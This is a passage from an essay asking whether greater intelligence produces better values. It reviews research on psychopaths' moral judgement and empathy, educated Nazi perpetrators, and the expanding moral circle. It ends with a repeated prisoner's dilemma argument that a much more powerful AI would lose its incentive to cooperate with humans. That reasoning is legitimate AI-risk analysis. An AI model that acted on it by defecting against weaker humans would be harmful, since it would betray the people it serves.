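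Both were almost certainly very able, but it is much less clear that both were psychopaths. The psychiatrists examined them 17 years before Cleckley's book and long before Hare's checklist, and those who testified for the defence were trying to save them from execution. A modern rater would have only old documents to work from. Leopold is a particularly doubtful case, because he spent much of his time after his release in 1958 working in a hospital in Puerto Rico. He may have had real concern for others, or he may only have wanted to look reformed.

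Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", entered Harvard at 16 and later taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. Between 1978 and 1995, he killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. In 1998, a court-appointed psychiatrist, Sally Johnson, provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a different condition from psychopathy, though others disputed the diagnosis. Kaczynski also wrote a long manifesto to justify his campaign against industrial society, so he may have killed because of his convictions.

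Whatever the diagnoses, these cases count against the claim that intelligence guarantees good conduct. So do the Nazi leaders who scored well on IQ tests at Nuremberg. Leopold and Loeb are a stronger example than Kaczynski, because a defender of the claim can reply that Kaczynski's illness had damaged his reasoning.

Famous cases can't show how often intelligence and cruelty go together, because clever murderers are more likely to become famous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 murderers are highly intelligent, and half of those 100 become famous, compared with 1% of the other 9,900. Then 50 of the 149 famous murderers, about a third, would be highly intelligent, compared with 1% of all murderers.

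## Do people who lack a conscience fail to understand morality?

Someone who believes that intelligence makes minds good can accept that clever psychopaths exist and still argue that they fail to understand something. If so, a better mind might correct the mistake. Scott Sumner reportedly explains psychopaths' lack of empathy this way, and Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, proposes to test the idea. If psychopaths can empathise but mostly don't, then the ability to understand other people does not automatically bring concern for them. McCluskey took his evidence from an answer by Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the experiments themselves are worth checking.

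Most psychopathic offenders seem to know roughly what everyone else knows about right and wrong. They might still not grasp what their victims feel. Their response to other people's pain is weaker than normal, but in some experiments it rose when researchers asked them to empathize.

### Telling moral rules from conventions

Developmental psychologists test whether children see that some rules do not depend on anyone's authority. They describe a child who talks in class and another who hits a classmate, and ask whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say talking would then be acceptable but hitting would not, as Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one.

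In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair reported giving this task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men. They were patients in secure psychiatric hospitals, and according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they were legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Blair expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, so that hitting someone would be fine if the authorities allowed it. Instead they treated conventions as moral rules, and tended to say that every transgression was wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected that the men wanted to show they respected rules because they hoped to be released.

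Many writers have nonetheless taken the result as evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality. Their explanation is that a person who feels nothing when others suffer never learns that suffering is a reason against an act, whatever a teacher or judge says. But Blair's patients gave the usual answer about hitting people. Their mistakes were about harmless acts, which is odd if what they fail to understand is why harm matters. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two further doubts. The stories were written for children, and young offenders with psychopathic traits made the opposite error from the adults, judging most of the acts permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would have opposite effects at different ages.

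Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave a revised version of the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners how many acts belonged in the moral group, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. Scores on some facets of psychopathy did, and so did IQ, which suggests that the task partly tests general ability.

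The researchers concluded only that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This is a weaker claim than saying that psychopaths do know. Someone with no moral feelings could pass the test by remembering what other people condemn, just as an atheist can sort mortal sins from lesser ones.

### Judging dilemmas, accidents and threats

Cima and her colleagues used a different test, giving 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no criminal record. In seven, a person could save several lives by harming someone at a distance, for instance by flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley towards one man instead of five. The other 14 involved direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people find direct harm much harder to accept.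 In a separate online sample, 672 Dutch adults approved of harm at a distance 75% of the time on average, and of direct harm 37% of the time.

All three groups of men showed this pattern, and their answers did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. Yet the psychopathic men's emotions seemed muted, because a stressful test significantly raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in theirs. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong "but simply don't care".

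Their evidence is too thin for such a firm statement. With only 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Eleven of the dilemmas involved directly harming one person to benefit others, and in eight of them the psychopathic men were on average more willing to do it. In four, the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. It is also unclear how psychopathic these men were. The researchers used a cutoff of 26 on Hare's checklist instead of the usual 30, and reported an average score of 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6. Scores cannot vary that much around 27.1 if everyone scored at least 26, so either the table contains an error or some of the men scored lower.

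The wording of the question also matters, because the men were asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it wrong?". Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated these questions and found that psychopathic traits affected only what people said they would choose. The Dutch experiment also didn't measure whether the men cared about right and wrong. The researchers inferred the men's indifference from their crimes and their diagnosis, which rests partly on a rater's opinion that a man is callous. This inference is reasonable, but the dilemmas provided no further evidence for it.

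Other experiments have found differences in judgement, mostly where a normal answer depends on taking the victim's suffering seriously. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to judge various harms, including accidental ones, such as when a woman poisons a friend's coffee with a powder she thinks is sugar. The psychopathic offenders judged these accidents more permissible than the others did. One explanation is that the friend's death upset them less, so they considered only the woman's innocent intention. But excusing an honest mistake isn't obviously a moral error, and many philosophers would say the psychopaths were right.

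In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) suggest that results have been inconsistent because most studies ask about physical injury. In three studies, they asked separately about injuring people and about frightening them. People with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others did, but their judgements about causing fear were impaired. Those judgements also predicted how often psychopathic people used aggression to get what they wanted. If they are right, a psychopath may know that breaking someone's arm is wrong and yet not see much wrong with terrifying them.

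People with higher psychopathy scores also tend to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Philosophers call such answers utilitarian because they favour the greatest total benefit. A person might give them because he cares about the people who would be saved, or because he doesn't much mind killing someone. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews experiments that tell these motives apart by varying whether an act does more good than harm and whether ordinary moral rules forbid or require it. Online volunteers with high psychopathy scores paid less attention to moral rules, a result that seems very robust. In several of the studies they also paid less attention to consequences, so they were not just choosing whatever did the most good.

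Questionnaires give similar results. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how strongly they supported five kinds of moral principle. The more psychopathic men gave less weight to preventing harm and to fairness. However, a man who says that fairness matters little to him may understand it very well and just be reporting his priorities honestly.

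*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), a meta-analysis of research on psychopathy and moral judgement, found only small associations between the two. Older studies scored how people justified their answers to questions such as whether a man may steal a medicine for his dying wife, and most found no deficit in psychopaths. The small average association makes it unlikely that a failure to understand morality explains why psychopaths in general behave so much worse than other people, though it doesn't rule out a serious failure of understanding in some of them.

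### What philosophers have made of these findings

Psychopaths appear in two philosophical arguments, and the arguments need opposite facts.

One is an argument against moral internalism, which holds that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive. If a psychopath sincerely judges that robbery is wrong but has no motive to avoid it, internalism is false. The argument works only if his moral judgement is intact.

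The other is an argument against moral rationalism, the view that moral judgement comes from reason alone. If psychopaths reason as well as other people but make defective moral judgements because of what they don't feel, then moral judgement requires emotion as well as reason. This argument works only if their moral judgement is defective, so Blair's experiment supports it, while Cima's supports the case against internalism, and nobody can rely fully on both.

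The philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's results against rationalism in 2002. He compared psychopaths with autistic children, who often have trouble working out what other people think but are upset by other people's distress, and who do tell moral rules from conventions. He concluded that telling them apart depends on an emotional response to suffering. To argue against the internalist, he told students about a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who says he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and asked whether the man really understood that it was wrong. Most said that he did. Their answers are evidence of what people ordinarily mean by understanding that something is wrong, but they can't show that any real criminal fits the description.

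Jeanette Kennett, defending rationalism, replied that psychopaths do not reason well. Acting for reasons requires some concern for one's own future, and many psychopaths ruin their plans on a whim. She contrasted them with autistic people who find it hard to empathize but are scrupulous about treating others fairly, which they do by working out what fairness requires. In her view, psychopaths lack these people's concern to act on good reasons. Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning, the thinking that fits actions to aims. In experiments, for example, psychopathic offenders often keep choosing an option after it has begun to cost them money.

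This reply matters to anyone who hopes that intelligence improves character, because if bad reasoning causes psychopaths' bad behavior, better reasoning might improve it. But carelessness about the future belongs mainly to the impulsive side of psychopathy, and someone who embezzles patiently for twenty years shows little sign of it. A rationalist has to find some other mistake in the embezzler's reasoning to explain his behavior. Kennett's autistic examples don't supply one, because those people already want to treat others fairly and use reason to find out how.

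Internalists can reply that people sometimes use "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean what others call wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who is unrelated to the checklist's author, pointed this out in 1952. A psychopath who uses the word this way isn't making a moral judgement, so his indifference is no problem for internalism. The prisoners who sorted moral from conventional acts may have been doing this. But the reply risks circularity, because if the only sign that a man's judgement is insincere is that it doesn't motivate him, no evidence could count against internalism.

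Other internalists note that their view requires only some motive, which may be very weak. A robber who feels slightly reluctant but goes ahead anyway is consistent with it. In Michael Smith's version, moral judgements motivate people only insofar as they are rational. A psychopath is then a counterexample only if his practical reasoning is sound, so the dispute again depends on the evidence that Kennett and Maibom cite.

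Levy argues that psychopaths may learn what morality requires without properly appreciating what it is to cause distress, and that this makes them less blameworthy. This incomplete understanding would also explain why they do fairly well on tests of moral knowledge but worse when the victim's fear is what matters.

In 2017, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths warned philosophers against relying so heavily on weak data. Much theory rests on Blair's study of twenty men, while studies that found no difference have received much less attention. Philosophers also write about "the psychopath" as if everyone with the label had the same deficits, which Hare's checklist does not guarantee. Its four affective items, such as lack of remorse, are worth at most 8 of the 40 points, so a man could score zero on all four and still reach 32, above the usual cutoff. Few people can have such a profile, but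 many who pass the cutoff must have some capacity for remorse, so an average for these men poorly describes a person who lacks a conscience altogether.

### Can psychopaths feel for others when asked?

Sumner's claim, as McCluskey reports it, is about empathy more than moral rules. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes the experiment that bears on it most directly, by Harma Meffert and colleagues. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people in three stages. The participants first watched short films of two people touching each other's hands in a loving, painful, dismissive or neutral way. The researchers then showed the films again and asked the participants to feel what the people in them were feeling. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, which showed the brain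 regions each participant used when he felt such touches himself.

During the first viewing, the psychopathic group showed less activity than the others in brain regions involved in movement, emotion and touch. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can empathise but do so less automatically.

Brain activity is an indirect measure of what someone feels, and no scan can show whether he wishes the other person well. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the usual reading of these results "somewhat speculative" because the evidence is purely neural. A man who follows the instruction may be working out that a bent finger hurts without sharing the pain.

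Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tried to deal with this last problem by asking people to strengthen their emotions. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist. When the participants simply watched, these 15 had weaker responses than the others in several brain regions linked to emotion. When they tried to feel more, their responses rose to about the level of the other offenders who were simply watching.

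The extra activity could reflect mental effort rather than emotion. To check, Shane and Groat also asked people to reduce their feelings, which takes effort too. Emotional regions were more active when people tried to feel more than when they tried to feel less, which makes effort a less likely explanation. But the pictures included snakes and spiders as well as crying people, so a man could succeed at this task without feeling anything for anyone else.

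A larger study points the other way. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 American prisoners while they looked at photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. When the 37 most psychopathic men imagined an accident happening to themselves, they responded at least as strongly as the least psychopathic in the anterior insula, a region active both when people feel pain and when they see it. When they imagined it happening to someone else, their response there was weaker. They also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, which often responds to rewards, and the researchers suggest that they may have enjoyed the thought of another person's pain. This is only a guess, because the region responds to many things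 besides pleasure.

These results may differ from Meffert's because the instructions differed. Meffert asked people to feel with the person on the screen, while Decety and colleagues asked them only to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which a psychopath can do without trying to feel anything. If so, thinking about another person's pain is not enough to move a psychopath, though deliberately trying to share it might be. Giving both instructions to the same prisoners could test this.

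For McCluskey's purposes, it matters more whether a rise in empathy changes behavior. Mayer and colleagues (2018), in *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, showed violent offenders and other people neutral videos and videos meant to arouse empathy. After each one, the participants divided money between themselves and someone who had no say in the split. The offenders gave less overall, but both groups gave substantially more after the emotional videos. This is better evidence than a brain scan would be that violent offenders can be moved by someone else's trouble. It applies less clearly to psychopaths, since the most psychopathic participants reported less empathy than the rest.

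### Does this refute Sumner?

McCluskey's chatbot told him that psychopaths can empathise but "typically choose not to" unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them. The studies support the part about prompting, with some exceptions. They don't show that psychopaths choose to be unmoved, because in every experiment the researcher decided when to call for empathy. The University of Groningen says that researchers still need to find out whether psychopaths switch empathy on and off to suit the situation.

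The results count against the idea that psychopaths are incapable of empathy. They also make it unlikely that a lack of general intelligence explains psychopaths' weaker response to other people's pain. Decety and colleagues matched their groups for IQ, and the most psychopathic prisoners averaged 103, slightly more than the least psychopathic, but they still responded less.

Sumner could answer that noticing other people's feelings without a reminder is part of cognition, and that psychopaths lack it. Shane and Groat mention two possible explanations for weak responses. Psychopaths may pay less attention to emotional information, or they may be less motivated to respond to it. Suppose a thief is so focused on a wallet that he doesn't notice its owner's fear. A mind that took in more of the scene would notice the fear and might stop. Another thief notices the fear but sees no reason to care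 about it. Greater intelligence would not give him a reason, though it might help him choose a better victim.

These experiments don't show how many psychopaths resemble each thief. McCluskey calls the evidence a "clear reason" not to expect that intelligent minds will automatically come to care about more and more beings. "Clear" is too strong for a few small and partly conflicting studies, but they do point in that direction. He also notes that Sumner is mainly arguing against people who are almost certain that AI will be a disaster, and agrees that doubt about whom future minds will care for should keep a sensible estimate of that risk below 90%. He thinks that going as low as 50% would require examining what goals developers are likely to train into AI systems.

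## Has learning kept educated people and societies from cruelty?

Scott Aaronson is optimistic about clever minds because, he argues, history shows that learning has made people kinder. This argument does not depend on what psychopaths can feel. Nazi Germany is a poor example for him, because educated Germans joined the party at high rates and most of the scientists who left had little choice. Many societies have become less cruel over the last three centuries. Better reasoning may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of wealth, trade and law.

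### The case that education improves people

Aaronson credits education with widening people's empathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He argues that if goals and intelligence were unrelated in practice, knowledge could not make anyone better, and teaching a person with bad values would only make him more dangerous. Since he believes that knowledge does make people better, he concludes that goals and intelligence are related.

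He grants that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but calls them mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues. He says first-rate scientists such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He also treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, which the more moral side won, in his view partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

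Even if knowledge improves people, it wouldn't necessarily improve every possible mind. Someone who reads about the slave ships may be horrified because he already dislikes suffering, while a reader who didn't mind suffering would learn the same facts without being horrified.

Schools and youth groups can also teach hatred. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic, half a century on, than Germans born earlier or later. But Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall found in 2019 that laws keeping western European teenagers in school longer made them less hostile to immigration. So education probably changes what people care about, as Aaronson says, but how it changes them depends partly on what the teachers want.

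### Who joined the Nazi party

By 1945, between 50% and 65% of non-Jewish German doctors had joined the Nazi party, according to *Health professionals played 'central role' in Nazi crimes* (2023), a news article on a report in the medical journal *The Lancet*. Older estimates are lower, at 45% in PHDN's *LIFE UNWORTHY OF LIFE* and around 49% from the historian Michael Kater. About a tenth of all Germans were members by the end of the war. Most doctors were adult men, who joined more often than other people, so the true gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. But doctors also joined more often than any other academic profession, and their share in the SS was seven times that of teachers.

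Many professors of medicine also joined the Nazi Party. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany* found proof of party membership for 63% of the institute directors who served under the regime. The real figure is probably higher, because many party files were deliberately destroyed at the end of the war. Membership was not strictly necessary, since two directors, Konrad Schübel in Erlangen and Wolfgang Heubner in Berlin, kept their posts from 1933 to 1945 without joining. Open protest was riskier than not joining. When the pharmacologist Otto Krayer refused to take over a dismissed Jewish colleague's chair in 1933, the government barred him from German universities, and he emigrated.

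Students were early supporters of the Nazis. The Nazi student league took control of the national students' union in July 1931, a year and a half before Hitler became chancellor, although only a small minority of students had joined the league. Very few professors belonged to the party before 1933, but many joined once it was in power.

Several things drew doctors to the Nazi Party. *The Nazification of German physicians, 1918-1937* (1998) describes a profession in economic and political distress, to which the Nazis offered prosperity, prestige and biological solutions to social problems. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* also points to habits that may be common in medicine generally, such as obedience to authority and a concern with preventing contamination. These explanations are hard to test, but they suggest that medical training made some Nazi ideas more attractive.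 Doctors took part in more than 300,000 forced sterilisations and in "euthanasia" programmes that killed at least 230,000 people.

The men who organised the genocide are a clearer case of cruelty among the educated than party members, some of whom joined only to keep a job. In January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. Nine of the 17 leaders of Einsatzgruppe A, one of four mobile units that shot Jews and others behind the German lines in the Soviet Union, also had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who commanded another of these units, had two doctorates.

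A German law doctorate took less work then than most doctorates do now, and the state recruited many of its senior officials from law graduates. An ordinary meeting about railways might have included nearly as many doctors of law. The figures therefore show that education didn't stop these men from planning and carrying out mass murder, but they don't show that it made anyone crueller.

They also weaken Aaronson's defence that the Nazi professors were second-rate. A mediocre professor is still much cleverer than most people. A few of the greatest scientists despised Nazism, but if intelligence and learning improve people's goals, mediocre professors and ordinary doctors should also have resisted it more than the average German did.

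### Why the scientists left

In April 1933, the Nazi regime passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. The Center for Jewish History's *Between Antisemitism and Activism* reports that it had forced out more than 1,300 academics by the end of the year. Estimates of the total vary. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025) reports that 14.3% of scholars and faculty lost their posts, about 90% of them on "racial" grounds and 9.3% on political ones. Holistic Primary Care, citing the *Lancet* report, gives nearly 20%, of whom 80% were Jews and the rest supposed enemies of the regime.

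On either count, the regime removed most of these people for their ancestry, whatever they thought of Hitler. Few scholars who could have stayed gave up their posts in protest. The physicist James Franck, who was Jewish but exempt from the law as a war veteran, resigned in protest in April 1933. Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, also left Berlin that year.

The historian Ute Deichmann, who surveyed chemists and biologists in Nazi Germany, told the Minnesota Daily that 25% of the chemists and 13% of the biologists had emigrated or lost their posts, and that the emigrants were more successful scientists as a group than those who stayed. The regime had targeted most of these emigrants because of their ancestry, so their success is weak evidence of how talent affects politics. Universities had often discriminated against Jews before 1933, and a Jewish scientist may have had to be better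 than his colleagues to get the same job.

The scientists Aaronson lists on the Allied side fit this explanation. Hans Bethe lost his post in Tübingen because his mother came from a Jewish family. Lise Meitner, also of Jewish descent, fled in 1938, and Enrico Fermi left Italy the same year because the new racial laws threatened his wife. Richard Feynman, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing were born in Allied countries. These cases support the claim that persecution drives talented people out of a country, but not that talented people are especially likely to oppose persecution.

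The best scientists who stayed had a mixed record. Planck pleaded with Hitler on behalf of Jewish scientists, but remained president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading research organisation, until 1937. The society dismissed over a hundred scholars, including 35 institute directors, according to T-invariant. Hilbert, who had already retired, supposedly told the Nazi education minister that there was no mathematics left in Göttingen, but Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler’s Germany* calls the story folklore.

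Some first-rate scientists were enthusiastic Nazis. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned against Einstein's "Jewish" science. Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein’s "Jewish Science"* notes that officials gave their "Aryan physics" a mixed reception and eventually ignored it. The brilliant mathematician Oswald Teichmüller joined the party in 1931 and led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures.

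Aaronson's examples and these counterexamples can't settle the matter, because anyone can choose names to suit either side. A better test would rank non-Jewish German scientists by their work before 1933 and then check who joined the Nazi Party. The ranking would have to come first, because otherwise the people doing it might rate a scientist lower for having been a Nazi.

### The war as a test of morality

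The Allied victory is weak evidence that morality attracts talent and that talent wins wars, because it is a single case and the Allies also had more people, oil and factories. The Soviet Union, whose government had shot or starved millions of its own people, did most of the fighting against the German army. Code-breaking by mathematicians such as Turing helped the Allies considerably, but the scientists at Los Alamos first tested an atomic bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The Republic lost the Spanish Civil War even though many leading writers and scientists supported it.

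Aaronson claims only that morality was part of the reason for the victory. That is plausible, since Germany drove away people who then worked for its enemies. But this depends on whether scientists can safely work for a government. A regime that wanted to conquer its neighbours but treated its scientists well would not have had this disadvantage.

### Testing the Nuremberg defendants

The Nuremberg trials gave the victors a rare chance to test the men at the top of the regime. Several American medical societies asked for psychological tests of the defendants. They also asked that any defendants who were executed be shot in the chest, so that their brains could be examined, according to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*. The army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley led the interviews, and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert assisted and translated.

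Gilbert gave 21 defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard IQ test of the time. The Vintage News (2016) reports that their average was 128, which puts a typical defendant in roughly the top 3% of the population. History Room (2021) lists scores from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht.

The test compares each person with others of his own age. Older people tend to do worse on some of its tasks, so Schacht, who was 68, needed fewer points to reach a given IQ than the 40-year-old architect Albert Speer. The older men's scores show that they were bright for their age, but they might not have outperformed a younger man with a lower IQ. The scores are approximate because Gilbert used a translated test with American norms.

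The table groups the scores by verdict.

| Verdict | Defendants tested | Average IQ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death sentence | 11 | 126 | 106–141 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120–138 |
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130–143 |

The more intelligent defendants got slightly better verdicts on average, but the groups are far too small for this to mean much, and a clever man may defend himself better in court. The high scores are evidence only against the claim that intelligence guarantees good conduct. They don't show that intelligence attracted people to Nazism, because most of these men had been ministers, generals or senior officials, jobs that usually require ability, and Allied leaders might have scored just as well.

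Kelley and Gilbert also gave the defendants Rorschach inkblot tests, but disagreed about the results. Kelley thought that similar men could be found in any country, while Gilbert considered some of the defendants, including Hermann Göring, to be psychopaths. In the 1970s, the psychologist Molly Harrower mixed some of the records with those of clergymen and psychiatric patients and asked experts to sort them, but the experts could not pick out the Nazis.

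This is evidence against a single Nazi personality that shows up in Rorschach inkblot tests. It doesn't show that the defendants had normal consciences, because the Rorschach is a poor measure of conscience and no checklist for psychopathy existed yet.

### The expanding circle

A better case for learning covers more than one country and one decade. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning gradually extends people's concern to more beings. Evolution gave humans some concern for their relatives and members of their group. To settle disputes within the group, people have to give reasons that others can accept, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they learn to argue as if everyone's interests counted. They may then notice that their own group is only one among many, and that its interests matter no more than those of outsiders. Singer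 compares reason to an escalator, because it can carry people further than they meant to go. He thinks the same reasoning leads to concern for animals, since they can suffer too.

The psychologist Steven Pinker connected this idea to intelligence tests in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average scores rose by about three IQ points per decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The largest gains were on abstract tasks, such as finding a pattern or saying what two things have in common. Pinker suggested that the habit of abstract thinking behind these gains also improved people's morals. For example, someone used to hypothetical questions is more likely to consider how he would feel if he woke up with a different skin colour, while someone used to thinking only about concrete situations may dismiss the question because that never happens.

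The timing only partly fits Pinker's suggestion. The gains in test scores came before or alongside the civil rights and women's movements, but scores were also rising during both world wars and the Holocaust. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, about a century before anyone devised an IQ test. Pinker credits earlier reforms partly to the spread of reading, a reasonable explanation, but one that is much harder to measure. Norwegian scores have fallen among men born after the mid-1970s, and Norway has not become noticeably crueller. Researchers also dispute how much of the Flynn effect reflects higher general intelligence and how much reflects practice with abstract problems.

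### Has the circle also shrunk?

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen questions the trend itself, arguing that people who describe an expanding circle of moral concern count the groups that have gained moral standing and overlook those that have lost it. The ancient Greeks and Romans took great care over the wishes of gods and dead ancestors. Modern people seldom do, and courts often set aside the conditions the dead attach to their property. Abortion also looks like a contraction of the circle to anyone who thinks a fetus is a person.

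The gods are the weakest of these examples, because people who stop believing in a god have changed their minds about what exists, not become less considerate. Gwern applies the same point to supposed moral progress, using an example from C. S. Lewis. Europeans stopped executing witches mainly because they stopped believing in them, which was no more an act of kindness than not setting mousetraps in a house without mice. Some apparent moral progress may therefore be progress in factual knowledge. Learning still helps, since fewer people die when judges know there are no witches, but this isn't evidence that it made the judges care more.

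Prisoners are a much stronger example, because nobody doubts that they exist and can suffer. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men are in solitary confinement on any given day, and another that 216,000 people were sexually abused in American detention in 2008. Official torture has come and gone more than once in Europe and China. Concern for one group can also grow while concern for another disappears. The Nazis passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, the same year they began removing Jews from public life.

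The philosopher Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, distinguishes the moral circle's width, or how many beings count, from its depth, or how much each one counts. Few societies treated women as having no moral standing at all, so their emancipation mostly added depth. Ruiz also thinks some beings have had negative weight, such as enemy soldiers whose deaths people celebrated. On this view, Gwern's examples undermine the idea of a single trend toward greater consideration for every kind of being, but they don't refute the claim that many humans now receive more consideration than they once did.

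### Wealth, trade and law

Even where the treatment of others has improved, better reasoning is only one possible cause. Wealth makes kindness easier. A family that struggles to survive the winter has little to spare for strangers, while a rich country can vaccinate foreign children at a cost its taxpayers hardly notice. Trade gives people a reason to keep foreigners alive and stay on good terms with them, although merchants also bought and sold slaves.

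Laws and courts can reduce violence without changing anyone's feelings. Historians estimate that England had around 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about 2 by 1800, well before the state made schooling compulsory in 1880. Courts probably account for some of the fall, because people who could sue their neighbours had less reason to attack them. *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) recommends relying on institutions in this way, so that moral progress does not require people to extend their natural sympathies any further.

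Reasoning may still have mattered, because someone had to think of the institutions and argue for them. But people can understand an argument without acting on it. Thomas Jefferson saw that slavery was on its way out, as Gwern points out, yet he kept his slaves. The United States ended slavery only after a civil war, which suggests that arguments alone had not persuaded enough slaveholders.

### Why a trend across societies says little about individuals

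Suppose that in 1900, 80% of people in some country approve of beating children, and people with high and low test scores approve equally often. By 2000, better schools have raised everyone's scores and a change in the law has made beating unacceptable, so only 20% approve, again regardless of score. Over the century, scores have risen and attitudes have become kinder, but at no time were people with higher scores kinder than their contemporaries with lower scores.

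Real data about groups can mislead us about individuals in the same way. In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson used the 1930 American census to show that states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates (a correlation of 0.53). Among individuals, the correlation was −0.12, so immigrants were slightly less likely to be literate than other people. The state correlation was positive because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read.

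We therefore need data on individuals. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2008 that British children with higher IQs at age 10 held more tolerant and egalitarian views at 30, which supports Pinker's suggestion. But most educated opinion in Britain favoured tolerance when they were growing up, and clever children may be quicker to learn which opinions educated people respect. In the early twentieth century, many educated people in Britain and the United States supported eugenics, including Karl Pearson, the statistician who developed the correlation coefficient. To tell whether intelligence itself makes people more humane, researchers would need similar data from places where educated opinion was cruel.

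## Would better reasoning give an agent better goals, or a reason to cooperate?

Data about Germans or Britons are evidence only about humans. To reach conclusions about any intelligent agent, some philosophers and economists argue from what reasoning is and what it can achieve. According to their arguments, even a selfish agent has good reasons to cooperate with anyone who can reward or punish it, but these reasons weaken as the agent becomes more powerful than its partners. The arguments that better reasoning would also improve an agent's final goals all depend on premises that philosophers dispute.

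In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead an agent to treat humans well. The agent might benefit from doing so, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each route is insufficient or unlikely to work in a very intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately make it work.

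### Cooperation as a means

An agent that cares nothing for others may still help them in order to get something back. *Benevolence* (2012), an article by Joshua Fox and other editors on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, lists reasons humans do this. People may expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehaviour. The editors think these reasons apply to an AI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is, because a much more intelligent AI would not care about the rewards and punishments humans could deliver.

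The repeated prisoner's dilemma can show how this happens. In the earlier example, a player got T = 5 for cheating a partner who cooperated, R = 3 when both cooperated and P = 1 when both cheated. A player did at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round was at least (T − R)/(T − P), which was 0.5. P is what a player gets from lasting conflict, and it is low partly because the other side fights back. If one side becomes stronger, so the other can hurt it less, the stronger side's P rises and its other payoffs stay the same.

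| Stronger side's payoff from conflict (P) | Chance of another round needed for cooperation to pay | Rounds it must expect in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 2/2.1 = 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 2/2 = 1 | No number is enough |

When P reaches 3, the stronger side does as well from conflict as from cooperation, so it gains 2 by cheating once and loses nothing afterwards. The weaker side may be as trustworthy and want peace as much as before, but it can no longer deter cheating by threatening conflict.

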